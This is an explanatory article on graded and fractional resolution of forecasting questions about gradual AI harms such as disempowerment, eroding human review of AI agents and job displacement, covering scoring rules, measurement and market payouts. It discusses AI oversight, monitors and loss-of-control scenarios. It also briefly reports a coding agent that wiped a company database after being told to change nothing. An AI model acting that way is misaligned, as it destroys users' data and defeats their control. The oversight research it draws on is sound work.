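# Graded and fractional resolution of forecasting questions about AI harms that come in degrees

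## Why yes-or-no questions fit gradual AI harms badly

Graded resolution is a family of methods for settling forecasting questions about things that happen by degrees. A forecasting question is a question about the future, such as whether a country's unemployment rate will stay above 5% until a given month, with written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters reply with probabilities. When the date arrives, a resolver (a person, a panel or a data source) supplies the official answer, called the resolution. Forecasting platforms use the resolution to score forecasters. Prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares in an answer, use it to decide what the shares pay.

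Most forecasting questions resolve to yes or no, which works well for elections and rocket launches. It works less well for some harms people expect from artificial intelligence, such as weaker human oversight of automated systems or the partial replacement of human workers. These harms may develop gradually, and there may never be a particular day on which they happen.

Question writers work hard to remove doubt about the answer. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, says that people who read a question's terms should be able to agree, before and after the event, whether an outcome satisfies them. "When will the United States collapse?" fails that test, and the *FAQ* suggests instead forecasting the country's score in the 2050 edition of the Freedom in the World report. Collapse is a matter of degree, and the replacement question has a numerical answer.

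A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can resolve as ambiguous when its rules turn out too vague. Metaculus can also annul a question, which cancels it without any scores or payouts. It routinely annuls conditional questions whose condition isn't met. For example, if forecasters estimated the chance of a recession should a certain candidate win, and that candidate loses, Metaculus annuls the question because there is nothing to check the estimates against.

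### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − x)², where p is the forecaster's probability of yes and x is the resolution, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. A forecaster who gives 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too. The same 80% forecast scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the answer is yes and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it is no.

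The two formulas differ most at the extremes, because the Brier score can never exceed 1 while log loss has no upper limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% reduces the log loss by only 0.009 if the event happens, but raises it from 4.6 to 6.9 if it doesn't. (Metaculus writes the score with the opposite sign, so that higher is better.) If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998.

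Both formulas are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, with higher scores being better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly reports 1/6 expects a score of (1/6 × 1/6) + (5/6 × 5/6) = 0.72. One who believes 1/6 but reports 5% expects 0.80, and reporting 0% does better still. The rule therefore rewards exaggeration, and a reader who sees "5%" can't tell what the forecaster believes.

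The Brier score removes that temptation, and the algebra is short. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and p the number they report. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the last term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. Someone who believes 80% but reports 90% expects a loss of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for reporting 80%. Under log loss, the figures are about 0.54 and 0.50.

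A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only on the question as written. If the question writers had to draw an arbitrary line to get a yes or a no, the rule encourages forecasters to report their honest probability that the harm will cross that line.

### Harms without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that some AI harms don't happen in a single event, in its account of the slow loss of human influence. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, and the paper argues that this less visible dependence is a large part of why they serve people. Wages, for example, have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, which is why consumers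 have money and firms make what consumers want.

If AI takes over labour and thinking, institutions no longer depend on people for them. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose out to firms that don't. States that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to care what citizens want. When people lose influence in one system, they find it harder to defend their influence in the others. This can go badly without any AI seizing power, and the paper stresses that no single breakthrough is necessary either. It describes a "cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" in how societies run.

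A yes-or-no question can miss a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, elections continue and oversight boards stay in place, but the boards have trouble controlling the AI systems that carry out policy. A question on whether humans will still formally be in charge in 2035 could resolve yes even if their formal authority gave them little control.

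Thresholds can still make sense in principle. The authors think the loss could become effectively irreversible, so there may be a real point of no return, and a yes-or-no question about it would be excellent. But they list locating such tipping points as an open research problem, so anyone who picks a cutoff today is guessing. In the meantime, they call for ongoing measurements, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

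In the reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones). The critic also asks whether people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge, and whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI is well aligned.

The point about responding in time, if anything, favors graded questions, since somebody has to notice the problem while it is still partial. The point about handing over decisions is a stronger objection to them, because a measure of how much people have delegated doesn't necessarily measure damage. Kulveit and colleagues themselves consider distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement an unsolved problem.

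### The administrative disempowerment question

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a good example of skilled question writers trying to force such a harm into a yes or a no. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with outstanding track records) about early signs that AI might cause human extinction, then wrote 75 forecasting questions from the results.

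One expert's sign was a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives in some important administrative domain, for instance through a blacklist or watchlist. The expert added that this would do significant harm and that the response would be insufficient. No resolver could settle a question worded that way, so the question writers turned it into five alternative triggers under the name "administrative disempowerment". The question resolves yes if any one of them occurs before 2030.

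| What AI systems restrict | Cutoff within one country | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Access to financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic entities' assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more |
| Voting (liberal democracies only) | At least 5% of citizens of voting age | One national election |
| Travel and movement | More than 3% of residents | At least 3 months |
| Internet access | More than 10% of the population | At least 3 months |
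| Certain housing or employment, by legal restriction | More than 5% of citizens | At least 1 year |

These numbers come with real-world comparisons. Disenfranchised felons make up about 2.5% of the US voting-age population, so the voting cutoff is roughly double an existing exclusion. About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry, so the housing and employment cutoff is 25 times the comparison figure. The cutoffs share no common standard, and it is hard to see how they could. The yes-or-no version also omits the expert's condition about an insufficient response.

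McCaslin and colleagues say that one goal for the whole set of questions was to adjust thresholds, or drop elements, that made a yes or a no too nearly certain. This makes the questions more informative, because forecasters' answers reveal little when everyone puts the probability at 1%. But it also means that a cutoff may sit where forecasters are unsure, which may not be where the harm becomes serious.

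Suppose an AI system wrongly strikes people off the electoral roll in a democracy with 100 million citizens of voting age. If it keeps 4.9% of them from voting, the voting trigger is not met, and the question resolves no unless another trigger is met. At 5.1%, which is 200,000 more people on top of 4.9 million, it resolves yes. A forecaster who had said 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, though the outcomes are practically the same. The question also resolves yes at both 5.1% and 50%, although a country that shuts out half its voters is hardly a democracy any more.

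The question also doesn't combine harms across its triggers. A country could fall just short of all five cutoffs at once, with people shut out of their bank accounts, the polls, the airports, the internet and the housing market, and the question would still resolve no. It could also resolve no if harm were spread thinly across many countries. This loses information that matters for a theory about many small shifts accumulating.

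Yes-or-no forecasts are also hard to interpret. The eight superforecasters in the study gave an average of 16%, and the five experts who answered gave 37%. The institute also put a lightly edited version of the question to the public. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the price on *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34%, while 16 forecasters on a Metaculus question with the same title gave 7.9%. These groups are tiny, and the spread may be mostly noise. But even with thousands of forecasters, readers couldn't tell from the percentages whether the gloomier group expects AI to exclude more people, or expects about the same amount of exclusion but thinks it will fall on the other side of the question's threshold.

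Forecasters may have pictured different things when they estimated the chance of a yes. McCaslin and colleagues also asked how a yes would change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One superforecaster thought a yes very unlikely, at 0.5%, but would have raised that estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The others put the chance of a yes at 18% on average. Three of them would not have changed their extinction estimate, and one would have lowered it. A yes covers everything from an overzealous fraud filter to something close to a takeover, so the forecasters probably didn't all have the same point on that range in mind, though their answers could also differ because they disagreed about what the same event would imply.

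A reader on Manifold similarly complained that the criteria are far from what most people would "intuitively consider" administrative disempowerment. The phrase suggested to this reader an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or deadly force. The complaint seems right about the title but less fair to the criteria, since the expert who supplied the idea was talking about blacklists and watchlists.

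The question was still useful. It ranked first among the questions for 2030, with both superforecasters and experts, on the study's main measure of how much people would learn about extinction risk from the answer. An arbitrary threshold can be informative, but it also discards a lot of information.

### How much, and how likely

An invented question, the review example, illustrates the loss: how far will human review of AI agents' consequential actions have eroded by the end of 2028? AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and their consequential actions include moving money and changing medical records. The degree of erosion, x, runs from 0, where people review every consequential action, to 1, where they review none. Measuring the points in between is a separate problem, so suppose for now that a resolver can do it.

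Forecaster A is certain that the degree will be 0.35. Forecaster B thinks there is a 50% chance of 0.1, a 30% chance of 0.4 and a 20% chance of 0.9. The expected degree is the average of the possible degrees, each weighted by its probability, and for B it is

(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.35.

So A and B have the same expected degree but quite different views of the future. A expects moderate erosion, while B thinks the most likely outcome is little change, with a one-in-five chance that review almost disappears. B's forecast is more worrying if there is a point of no return high on the scale.

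A yes-or-no version needs a binary threshold, a cutoff at or above which the question resolves yes. The choice of threshold can change which forecaster looks more pessimistic, even when neither has changed their mind. With a threshold of 0.3, A says 100% and B says 50%, so A looks more pessimistic. With a threshold of 0.5, A says 0% and B says 20%, so B looks more pessimistic.

Three graded formats offer a way around the single cutoff or around a forced verdict:

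- In fractional resolution, the resolver gives a value between 0 and 1 for the degree of the harm.
- In probabilistic resolution, the resolver gives a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a yes-or-no event occurred.
- In a numeric-range question, forecasters spread their probability over the possible values of a quantity, and the question resolves to the measured number.

Fractional and probabilistic resolution are easy to confuse because both can produce the same number. Suppose the official answer to the review example is 0.35. If the resolution is fractional, review has gone 35% of the way from complete to absent, and the resolver may be certain of this. If it is probabilistic with a threshold of 0.5, the resolver thinks there is a 35% chance that erosion reached the threshold. The true degree could then be, for example, 0.1 or 0.9.

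## Measuring the degree of a harm

The review example works only if a resolver can assign a number such as 0.35 to the state of the world at the end of 2028. Someone has to choose a quantity to measure, define what counts as 0 and 1, choose a curve between them, name a source and a date, and decide how much of the change to attribute to AI. Question writers should make these choices before the question opens, so that forecasters don't have to predict the resolver's preferences as well as what happens in the world.

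### From a state of the world to a number

To make "human review" measurable, a question writer can use the share of consequential actions that a person approves before they take effect, provided the question also lists the consequential actions and defines approval.

The definition of approval can decide the whole answer. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead. A second system looked over the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checking, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. If a check by software counts as review, these agents were under complete review. If only the 50 cases count, there was almost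 none. (Neither version counts employees who supervise the agents they work with.)

The endpoints come next. If m is the measured value, a the value that counts as 0 and b the value that counts as 1, then

x = (m − a)/(b − a).

In the review example, a is 100% of consequential actions reviewed and b is 0%. If people review 65% of them at the end of 2028, x = (65 − 100)/(0 − 100) = 0.35. If people review only 80% on the day the question opens, however, the degree starts at 0.2. To measure only new erosion, the question writer could set a at 80%, and the same 65% would give 15/80, or about 0.19. Either choice is defensible, as long as forecasters know which one applies.

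The formula is linear between the endpoints, so each percentage point of review lost adds the same amount to x. A question writer who thinks the early losses hardly matter could square the result, which turns 0.35 into 0.12. The review example keeps the linear formula, so its x measures how much review has been lost, and the damage may well grow faster than x.

The question must also specify a source and a date. It could name auditors who draw 2,000 consequential actions at random from December 2028 and look for evidence that a human decided on each one. If they find it for 1,300, the question resolves at 0.35, the share of actions without such evidence, with a margin of error of about 0.02 from sampling alone.

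The last decision, how much of the change to credit to AI, is often the hardest, because it requires a guess about a world without AI. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had internal data and staff interviews, but according to Globaia's summary, it could only guess, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

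A resolver with less access will do worse. It is usually better to choose a quantity defined in terms of AI, as the review example does by counting only AI agents' actions. Even then, companies might cut reviewers because of a recession, so the question should state whether that counts.

### Counting approvals

The closest thing to real data for the review example is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but users could let it run a whole session without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. If x is the share of sessions in which nobody approves individual steps, x is about 0.2 for beginners and over 0.4 for experienced users. These figures compare groups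 of users rather than years, so a forecaster can't simply extrapolate from them to 2028.

A measured share also depends heavily on which actions are counted. Anthropic separately examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by other companies' agents through its public interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which suggests a degree of 0.27. But only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The overall figure would change by less than one percentage point if humans were involved in none of those 8,000 rather than all of them. Readers can learn almost nothing from the overall average about the actions that matter most, so the review example has to count consequential actions separately.

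The 73% figure has other weaknesses that would affect any question resolved with it. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers had people checking the results later.

Shares can also jump for reasons that have little to do with users. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Instead of asking the user, the software now passes each action to an automated classifier, which blocks those it flags as dangerous. Users who never change their settings went from approving each action to approving few of them. A forecaster who had studied years of user behavior could miss such a jump because it depended on one company's product decision. The share is still worth measuring, since a default can change human oversight as much as a million individual choices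 can. But the question should specify whether an automated check counts as review, or the resolver will have to decide afterward.

### Ladders of levels

When a harm has no obvious thing to count, a question writer can describe a series of levels in words and ask the resolver which description fits best. The difficulty is in attaching numbers to the levels.

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, combines a ladder of levels with a measured share. It gives the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that has reached each level of a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks involved in building AI and rated each from 0 to 5. The table adds two ways of turning the scale's levels into degrees, both invented for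 illustration.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Equal steps | Steps weighted toward the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as lookups | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Speeds up parts; a human drives and reviews everything | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task while a human supervises and approves | 0.8 | 0.7 |
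| 5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | 1 | 1 |

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, Mint reports. Suppose that exactly 90% was at level 3 or above and that the rest was at level 2. With equal steps, the average degree of automation is

(0.26 × 0.8) + (0.64 × 0.6) + (0.10 × 0.4) = 0.63.

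With the other set of values it is 0.38. The research is the same in both cases, and the wording of the levels gives no reason to prefer either answer. Moving from level 0 to level 1 means that a researcher sometimes asks a chatbot a question, while moving from level 4 to level 5 means that nobody supervises the work any more. Equal steps count these as the same amount of change, which seems hard to defend if the question is about oversight.

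The ratings also depend on judgment. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". Anthropic had its own models rate the company's work from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A resolver could reduce the problem by having people rate a random sample blind. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for rating noise to explain, but noise could explain the difference between 26% and 30% if a forecasting question depended on it.

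*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the British AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control over AI. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

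The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. It plotted these on two axes from 0 to 100, one for severity and one for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Because cost had to stand in for both, each scenario got the same estimate on both axes, and the graph contains less information than its two dimensions suggest. The conversion from dollars is

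score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion).

A few values show what this does. The descriptions of the first and fourth rows are arithmetic from the formula.

| Economic cost | Score | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| $23 million | 50 | Halfway up the scale |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | Boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control |
| $30 billion | 71 | Cheapest of the 12 scenarios |
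| $275 trillion | 98 | Half the maximum cost |
| $550 trillion | 100 | Top of the scale |

So a score of 50 corresponds to a loss of $23 million, and half the maximum loss scores 98. A logarithmic scale makes sense on a graph of events whose losses differ by a factor of many thousands. Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary, say that none of their boundaries are exact, and don't propose using them to resolve forecasts. But dividing the scores by 100 and treating the results as degrees of harm would produce strange averages. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of no loss and a 50% chance of extinction would have an expected degree of 0.5, the same as a forecaster who is certain of a $23 million loss, which a large company could absorb.

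Scoring the three levels as 0, 0.5 and 1 instead of in dollars wouldn't help much, because everything from a $1.4 billion cyberattack to a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people could get 0.5. A resolver can report a level by name without claiming how far apart the levels are. But once forecasters average the levels, those distances matter, and the question writer has to justify them.

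Definitions also differ on the least severe cases that count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. They read this as loss of control under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where the test is whether humans can reliably direct a model, but not under the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Their own severity scale leaves out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain, so measuring this most gradual of harms would require a different scale.

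### Weighted indexes

An index combines many questions into one number, so it can add up five near misses, which the administrative disempowerment question couldn't do. Metaculus runs several, which it calls Indexes, on a scale from −100 to 100. Whoever creates an index picks a set of questions related to something vague but important, such as how ready the world will be for AI as capable as people in 2030. Each question gets a weight for how informative it is and a direction, which determines whether a yes moves the index up or down. The index is the weighted average.

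In a small invented index of human oversight of AI agents, higher scores are better. In the simplest version, each question contributes 100 × (2g − 1), where g is the probability of its good answer. The contribution ranges from −100, when the bad answer is certain, to 100, when the good answer is certain.

| Question, for the end of 2028 | Chance of yes | Contribution | Equal weights | Stress on law | Stress on audits |
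|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the law require a person to approve large payments by AI agents? (yes is good) | 70% | +40 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Will most large hospitals let agents change medical records without approval? (yes is bad) | 40% | +20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Will reviewers miss over half the planted errors in an official audit? (yes is bad) | 90% | −80 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Index** | | | **−7** | **+10** | **−26** |

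With the stress on law, for instance, the sum is (5 × 40 + 3 × 20 − 2 × 80)/10 = +10. The forecasts are the same in the last three columns, yet oversight looks mildly good in one and clearly bad in another. On a scale of harm from 0 to 1, where 100 becomes 0 and −100 becomes 1, the three versions are 0.53, 0.45 and 0.63.

Metaculus treats the weights in its index on readiness for human-level AI as a matter of opinion. Workshop participants each distributed ten points among candidate questions, and Metaculus said it hoped readers would disagree with the result. This is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but weights used to resolve a forecasting question must at least stay fixed from the day it opens.

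Averaging has two further problems. Each of the three questions contributes either 100 or −100 when it resolves, so an equally weighted index can only end at −100, −33, 33 or 100. The thresholds still affect the index, and only a large number of questions smooths them out. An average also lets a good result on one question cancel a bad result on another. If reviewers miss most errors, a law requiring their approval may do very little good, but the index would still count it in full.

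The choice of questions can matter as much as the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post about an index of 153 questions on American democracy, praises the index's transparency but raises a concern about who picked the questions. One question on bribery mentions payments through a cryptocurrency, which the post associates with only one party so far. Readers can't tell whether the method is mentioned because it is a real danger or because the authors looked harder for one side's misdeeds.

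The post also casts doubt on the index's figures for the years before its launch in 2025. Those figures come from checking how many of the 2025 questions had already come true in earlier years, such as 2021. People who write questions tend to choose things that are new and haven't happened yet, so the past looks safer than it was. An index of AI harms would have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, since nobody in 2021 was asking about agents that change medical records.

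### When people use more AI without losing control

All of these scales are open to the objection that delegation isn't necessarily harmful. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. Many of those people will be glad of the help, and they may not be disempowered in any important sense.

Anthropic's data lend this some support. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A scale that counted only approvals would show a loss of oversight among people who may be paying closer attention than before.

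Approvals may have given little protection in the first place. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

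Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may do better at work than they did in the study. But suppose a company that has reviewed everything by hand switches to the classifier. If only human review counts, x in the review example rises from 0 to 1, while the share of dangerous commands that get through falls, by the study's figures, from 86% to 11%.

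The scale describes that company accurately. Its employees now depend on a classifier from the same firm as the agent, and someone worried about the gradual loss of human influence would want to know that. But x measures how much human review has disappeared, so a question writer who puts "harm" in the title claims more than the number supports.

The measure could instead count only effective review, which is the share of actions that people review multiplied by the share of bad ones they catch. With 65% reviewed and a catch rate of 13.6%, effective review is about 9%, and the degree would be 0.91 instead of 0.35. But a company that reviewed every action would already be at 0.86. Most of the erosion measured on this scale would reflect review that never worked, so a question writer who wants to measure change would have to move the scale's starting point.

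*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes detecting rubber-stamping much as the study does, by sending reviewers cases they should flag and seeing whether they do. The share they miss is already a number between 0 and 1. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. Prediction matters because people have little control over a system if they can't tell what it will do, just as someone given a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons hasn't gained much power. A resolver could ask operators to forecast an agent's next hundred decisions and count the errors. Self-reports are easier to collect but probably the weakest of the three measures, since the testers who approved dangerous commands might well have said that they were in charge.

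A commenter on the post says that planted cases will catch many failures, but mostly the expected kinds, and will miss the institutional reasons why oversight fails even when it could succeed. An organization may refuse to act on a warning because it fears liability, or may act too slowly. This is a good reason to track planted cases past the reviewers to the organization's response. If reviewers flag 60 of 100 planted cases and the organization stops 30 in time, the failure rate is 0.4 for the reviewers and 0.7 for the organization. Some of the problem would remain, because stopping a real payment may anger a customer, while stopping a fake one has no downside for the organization.

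Any single measure also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. A company that wants a high review share can tell its staff to click "approve" faster, though publishing the review share next to the planted-case result would at least reveal this. A follow-up to Kulveit and colleagues, by one of the co-authors, lists this loss of reliability among the open problems in measuring gradual disempowerment, along with how to assemble a representative set of indicators and how to allow for important things that nobody can measure well.

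### Partial displacement in one occupation

The same decisions apply to the partial replacement of human workers. One quantity that is practical to measure is the share of tasks in a single occupation that are done without a person. In a hypothetical example, the occupation is insurance claims clerk, the scale runs from 0 (people do all of the tasks) to 1 (people do none), and the data come from a survey of insurers in December 2028.

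| Task | Share of working time when the question opens | Share done without a person in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering claim details | 40% | 90% |
| Checking documents | 30% | 50% |
| Phoning claimants | 20% | 10% |
| Settling disputed claims | 10% | 0% |

The degree of displacement is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.53 if tasks are weighted by working time, and 0.38 if they count equally. Working time seems the better weight for a question about labor, but it should be measured as of the day the question opens, because a task that AI has taken over no longer takes any working time.

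The question writer next has to decide how much of the automation to credit to AI. If a third of the automated data entry is due to an ordinary web form where claimants enter their own details, AI's share of that task is 60%, and the total drops from 0.53 to 0.41. The writer also needs a rule for tasks that disappear. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos for each other as human researchers do, and an insurer's phone calls could also become unnecessary.

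Existing measures mostly track what AI could do. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 estimates the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. It finds that Claude is proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking real tasks from a job and regularly testing AI on them. Both would help a forecaster, but a resolver needs to know what work employers have stopped paying people to do, which may lag far behind what AI can do.

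A value of 0.53 also doesn't mean that 53% of the clerks have lost their jobs. An insurer could keep all of them and process twice as many claims, or close its claims department because too few tasks remain to justify it. A question about livelihoods would have to measure employment or wages as well.

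## Resolving to a fraction: payouts, scores and what the forecast means

Once a resolver has settled on a number such as 0.35, a market has to turn it into payouts and a forecasting platform into scores. Both can do so with small changes to the methods they use for yes-or-no questions. A forecast of 35% then becomes an estimate of how far the harm will go, instead of the chance that it will happen.

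### Splitting the payout

Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which dates from after March 2022, explains how shares pay out. Traders buy YES or NO shares. If the market's creator resolves it to yes, each YES share pays M$1 (one unit of the site's play money) and each NO share pays nothing. A resolution to no reverses the payouts. The creator can also resolve the market to a percentage, in which case each YES share pays that percentage of M$1 and each NO share pays the rest. At 30%, 100 YES shares pay M$30 and 100 NO shares pay M$70.

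One YES share and one NO share together still pay M$1, whatever percentage the creator chooses. Manifold creates the two kinds in equal numbers, so the percentage changes how the two sides divide the total payout but not its size.

Suppose the review example trades at M$0.25 for a YES share and M$0.75 for NO. One trader buys 100 YES shares for M$25, another buys 100 NO shares for M$75, and neither purchase moves the price much. If the market resolves at 0.35, the YES shares pay M$35 and the NO shares pay M$65, so the first trader gains M$10 and the second loses M$10. In general, a trader who buys YES profits if the market resolves above the price they paid. Manifold's *Community FAQ* gives the example of a market that resolves at 75%, where people who bought YES below 75% usually profit and people who bought above it usually lose.

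Forecaster B gives a 50% chance to a degree of 0.1, a 30% chance to 0.4 and a 20% chance to 0.9, so B expects 100 YES shares to pay M$10, M$40 or M$90. Weighted by those chances, the average payout is M$35. B should buy at any price below M$0.35 per share, even though B thinks the most likely payout is M$10, which would lose M$15 on 100 shares bought at M$0.25 each.

A market can also use the degree to settle a conditional bet, such as a bet that AI agents will cause a major accident if human review erodes. Platforms normally annul such bets when the condition isn't met, but this condition can be partly met. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, describes a rule from work by Milne that cancels the bet in proportion to how far the condition falls short. If erosion reaches 0.35, the bookmaker returns 65% of the stake and cuts the prize to 35% of its original value. Someone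 who paid $0.40 for a bet with a prize of $1 gets $0.26 back, plus $0.35 if the accident happens.

The fair price of this bet gives more weight to scenarios in which erosion goes further. If B thinks an accident is certain at 0.9 and impossible at 0.1 or 0.4, B's fair price is (0.2 × 0.9)/0.35, or about $0.51, even though B gives the 0.9 scenario only a 20% chance. Traders who read the price as an ordinary conditional probability would misunderstand it.

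### What a proportional price reveals

Markets that pay by degree are older than Manifold. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) distinguish three types of contract by what their prices reveal about traders' expectations. The last two columns of the table apply these types to the review example. Forecaster A is again certain that the degree will be 0.35.

| Contract | Payout | What it reveals | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
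|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all, with a threshold of 0.5 | $1 if x reaches 0.5, otherwise nothing | Probability of reaching the threshold | Price of $0 | Price of $0.20 |
| Index, or proportional | $x | Mean | Price of $0.35 | Price of $0.35 |
| Spread | Costs $1 and pays $2 if x is above a cutoff that traders bid on | Median | Cutoff of 0.35 | Any cutoff from 0.1 to just under 0.4 |

Manifold's percentage rule turns a winner-takes-all contract into a proportional one. The proportional contract pays the same as 100 winner-takes-all contracts that pay one cent each, with thresholds at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If x is 0.35, 35 of them pay. Using all 100 thresholds avoids having to pick one arbitrarily, but weighting them equally is still a choice, and it is the same choice as using a linear scale.

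Proportional contracts have a good record where an official count exists. The Iowa Electronic Market began in 1988 with a contract that paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a presidential candidate won. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that over the four elections from 1988 to 2000, its prices in the final week missed the vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. This suggests that traders have no special difficulty with a quantity that comes in degrees, though a vote share is much easier to settle than the erosion of human review.

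The price equals the mean only if traders care about money equally in every outcome. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this is a reasonable assumption when the sums are small, but they note that it can fail when the outcome affects how much traders value an extra dollar. A real-money contract on a serious AI harm could have this problem, because a YES share works a little like insurance. Suppose B expects a dollar to be worth twice as much in the world where review has almost disappeared, perhaps because B would be out of work there. B would then pay up to

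(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9)/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.44

for a share with an expected payout of $0.35. (The 0.4 in place of 0.2 reflects the double value of a dollar.) A reader of the price would conclude that B expects more erosion than B really does. Play money mostly avoids the problem, since nobody can pay rent with it.

### Scoring against a fraction

A platform without a market needs a scoring formula that accepts fractions. Let S(p, 1) be the score that a forecast p gets when the answer is yes, and S(p, 0) the score it gets when the answer is no. Any such rule extends to a fractional resolution x as follows:

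S(p, x) = x·S(p, 1) + (1 − x)·S(p, 0).

If the review example resolves at 0.35, each forecaster gets 35% of the score for a yes plus 65% of the score for a no. Under log loss, a forecast of 0.8 gets (0.35 × 0.223) + (0.65 × 1.609) = 1.12, and a forecast of 0.35 gets 0.65.

If the original rule is proper, the extended rule rewards forecasters for reporting their expected degree. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the degree could be x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Let m be the expected degree, the sum of the terms qᵢxᵢ. The forecaster's expected score for reporting p is the sum of

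qᵢ·[xᵢ·S(p, 1) + (1 − xᵢ)·S(p, 0)]

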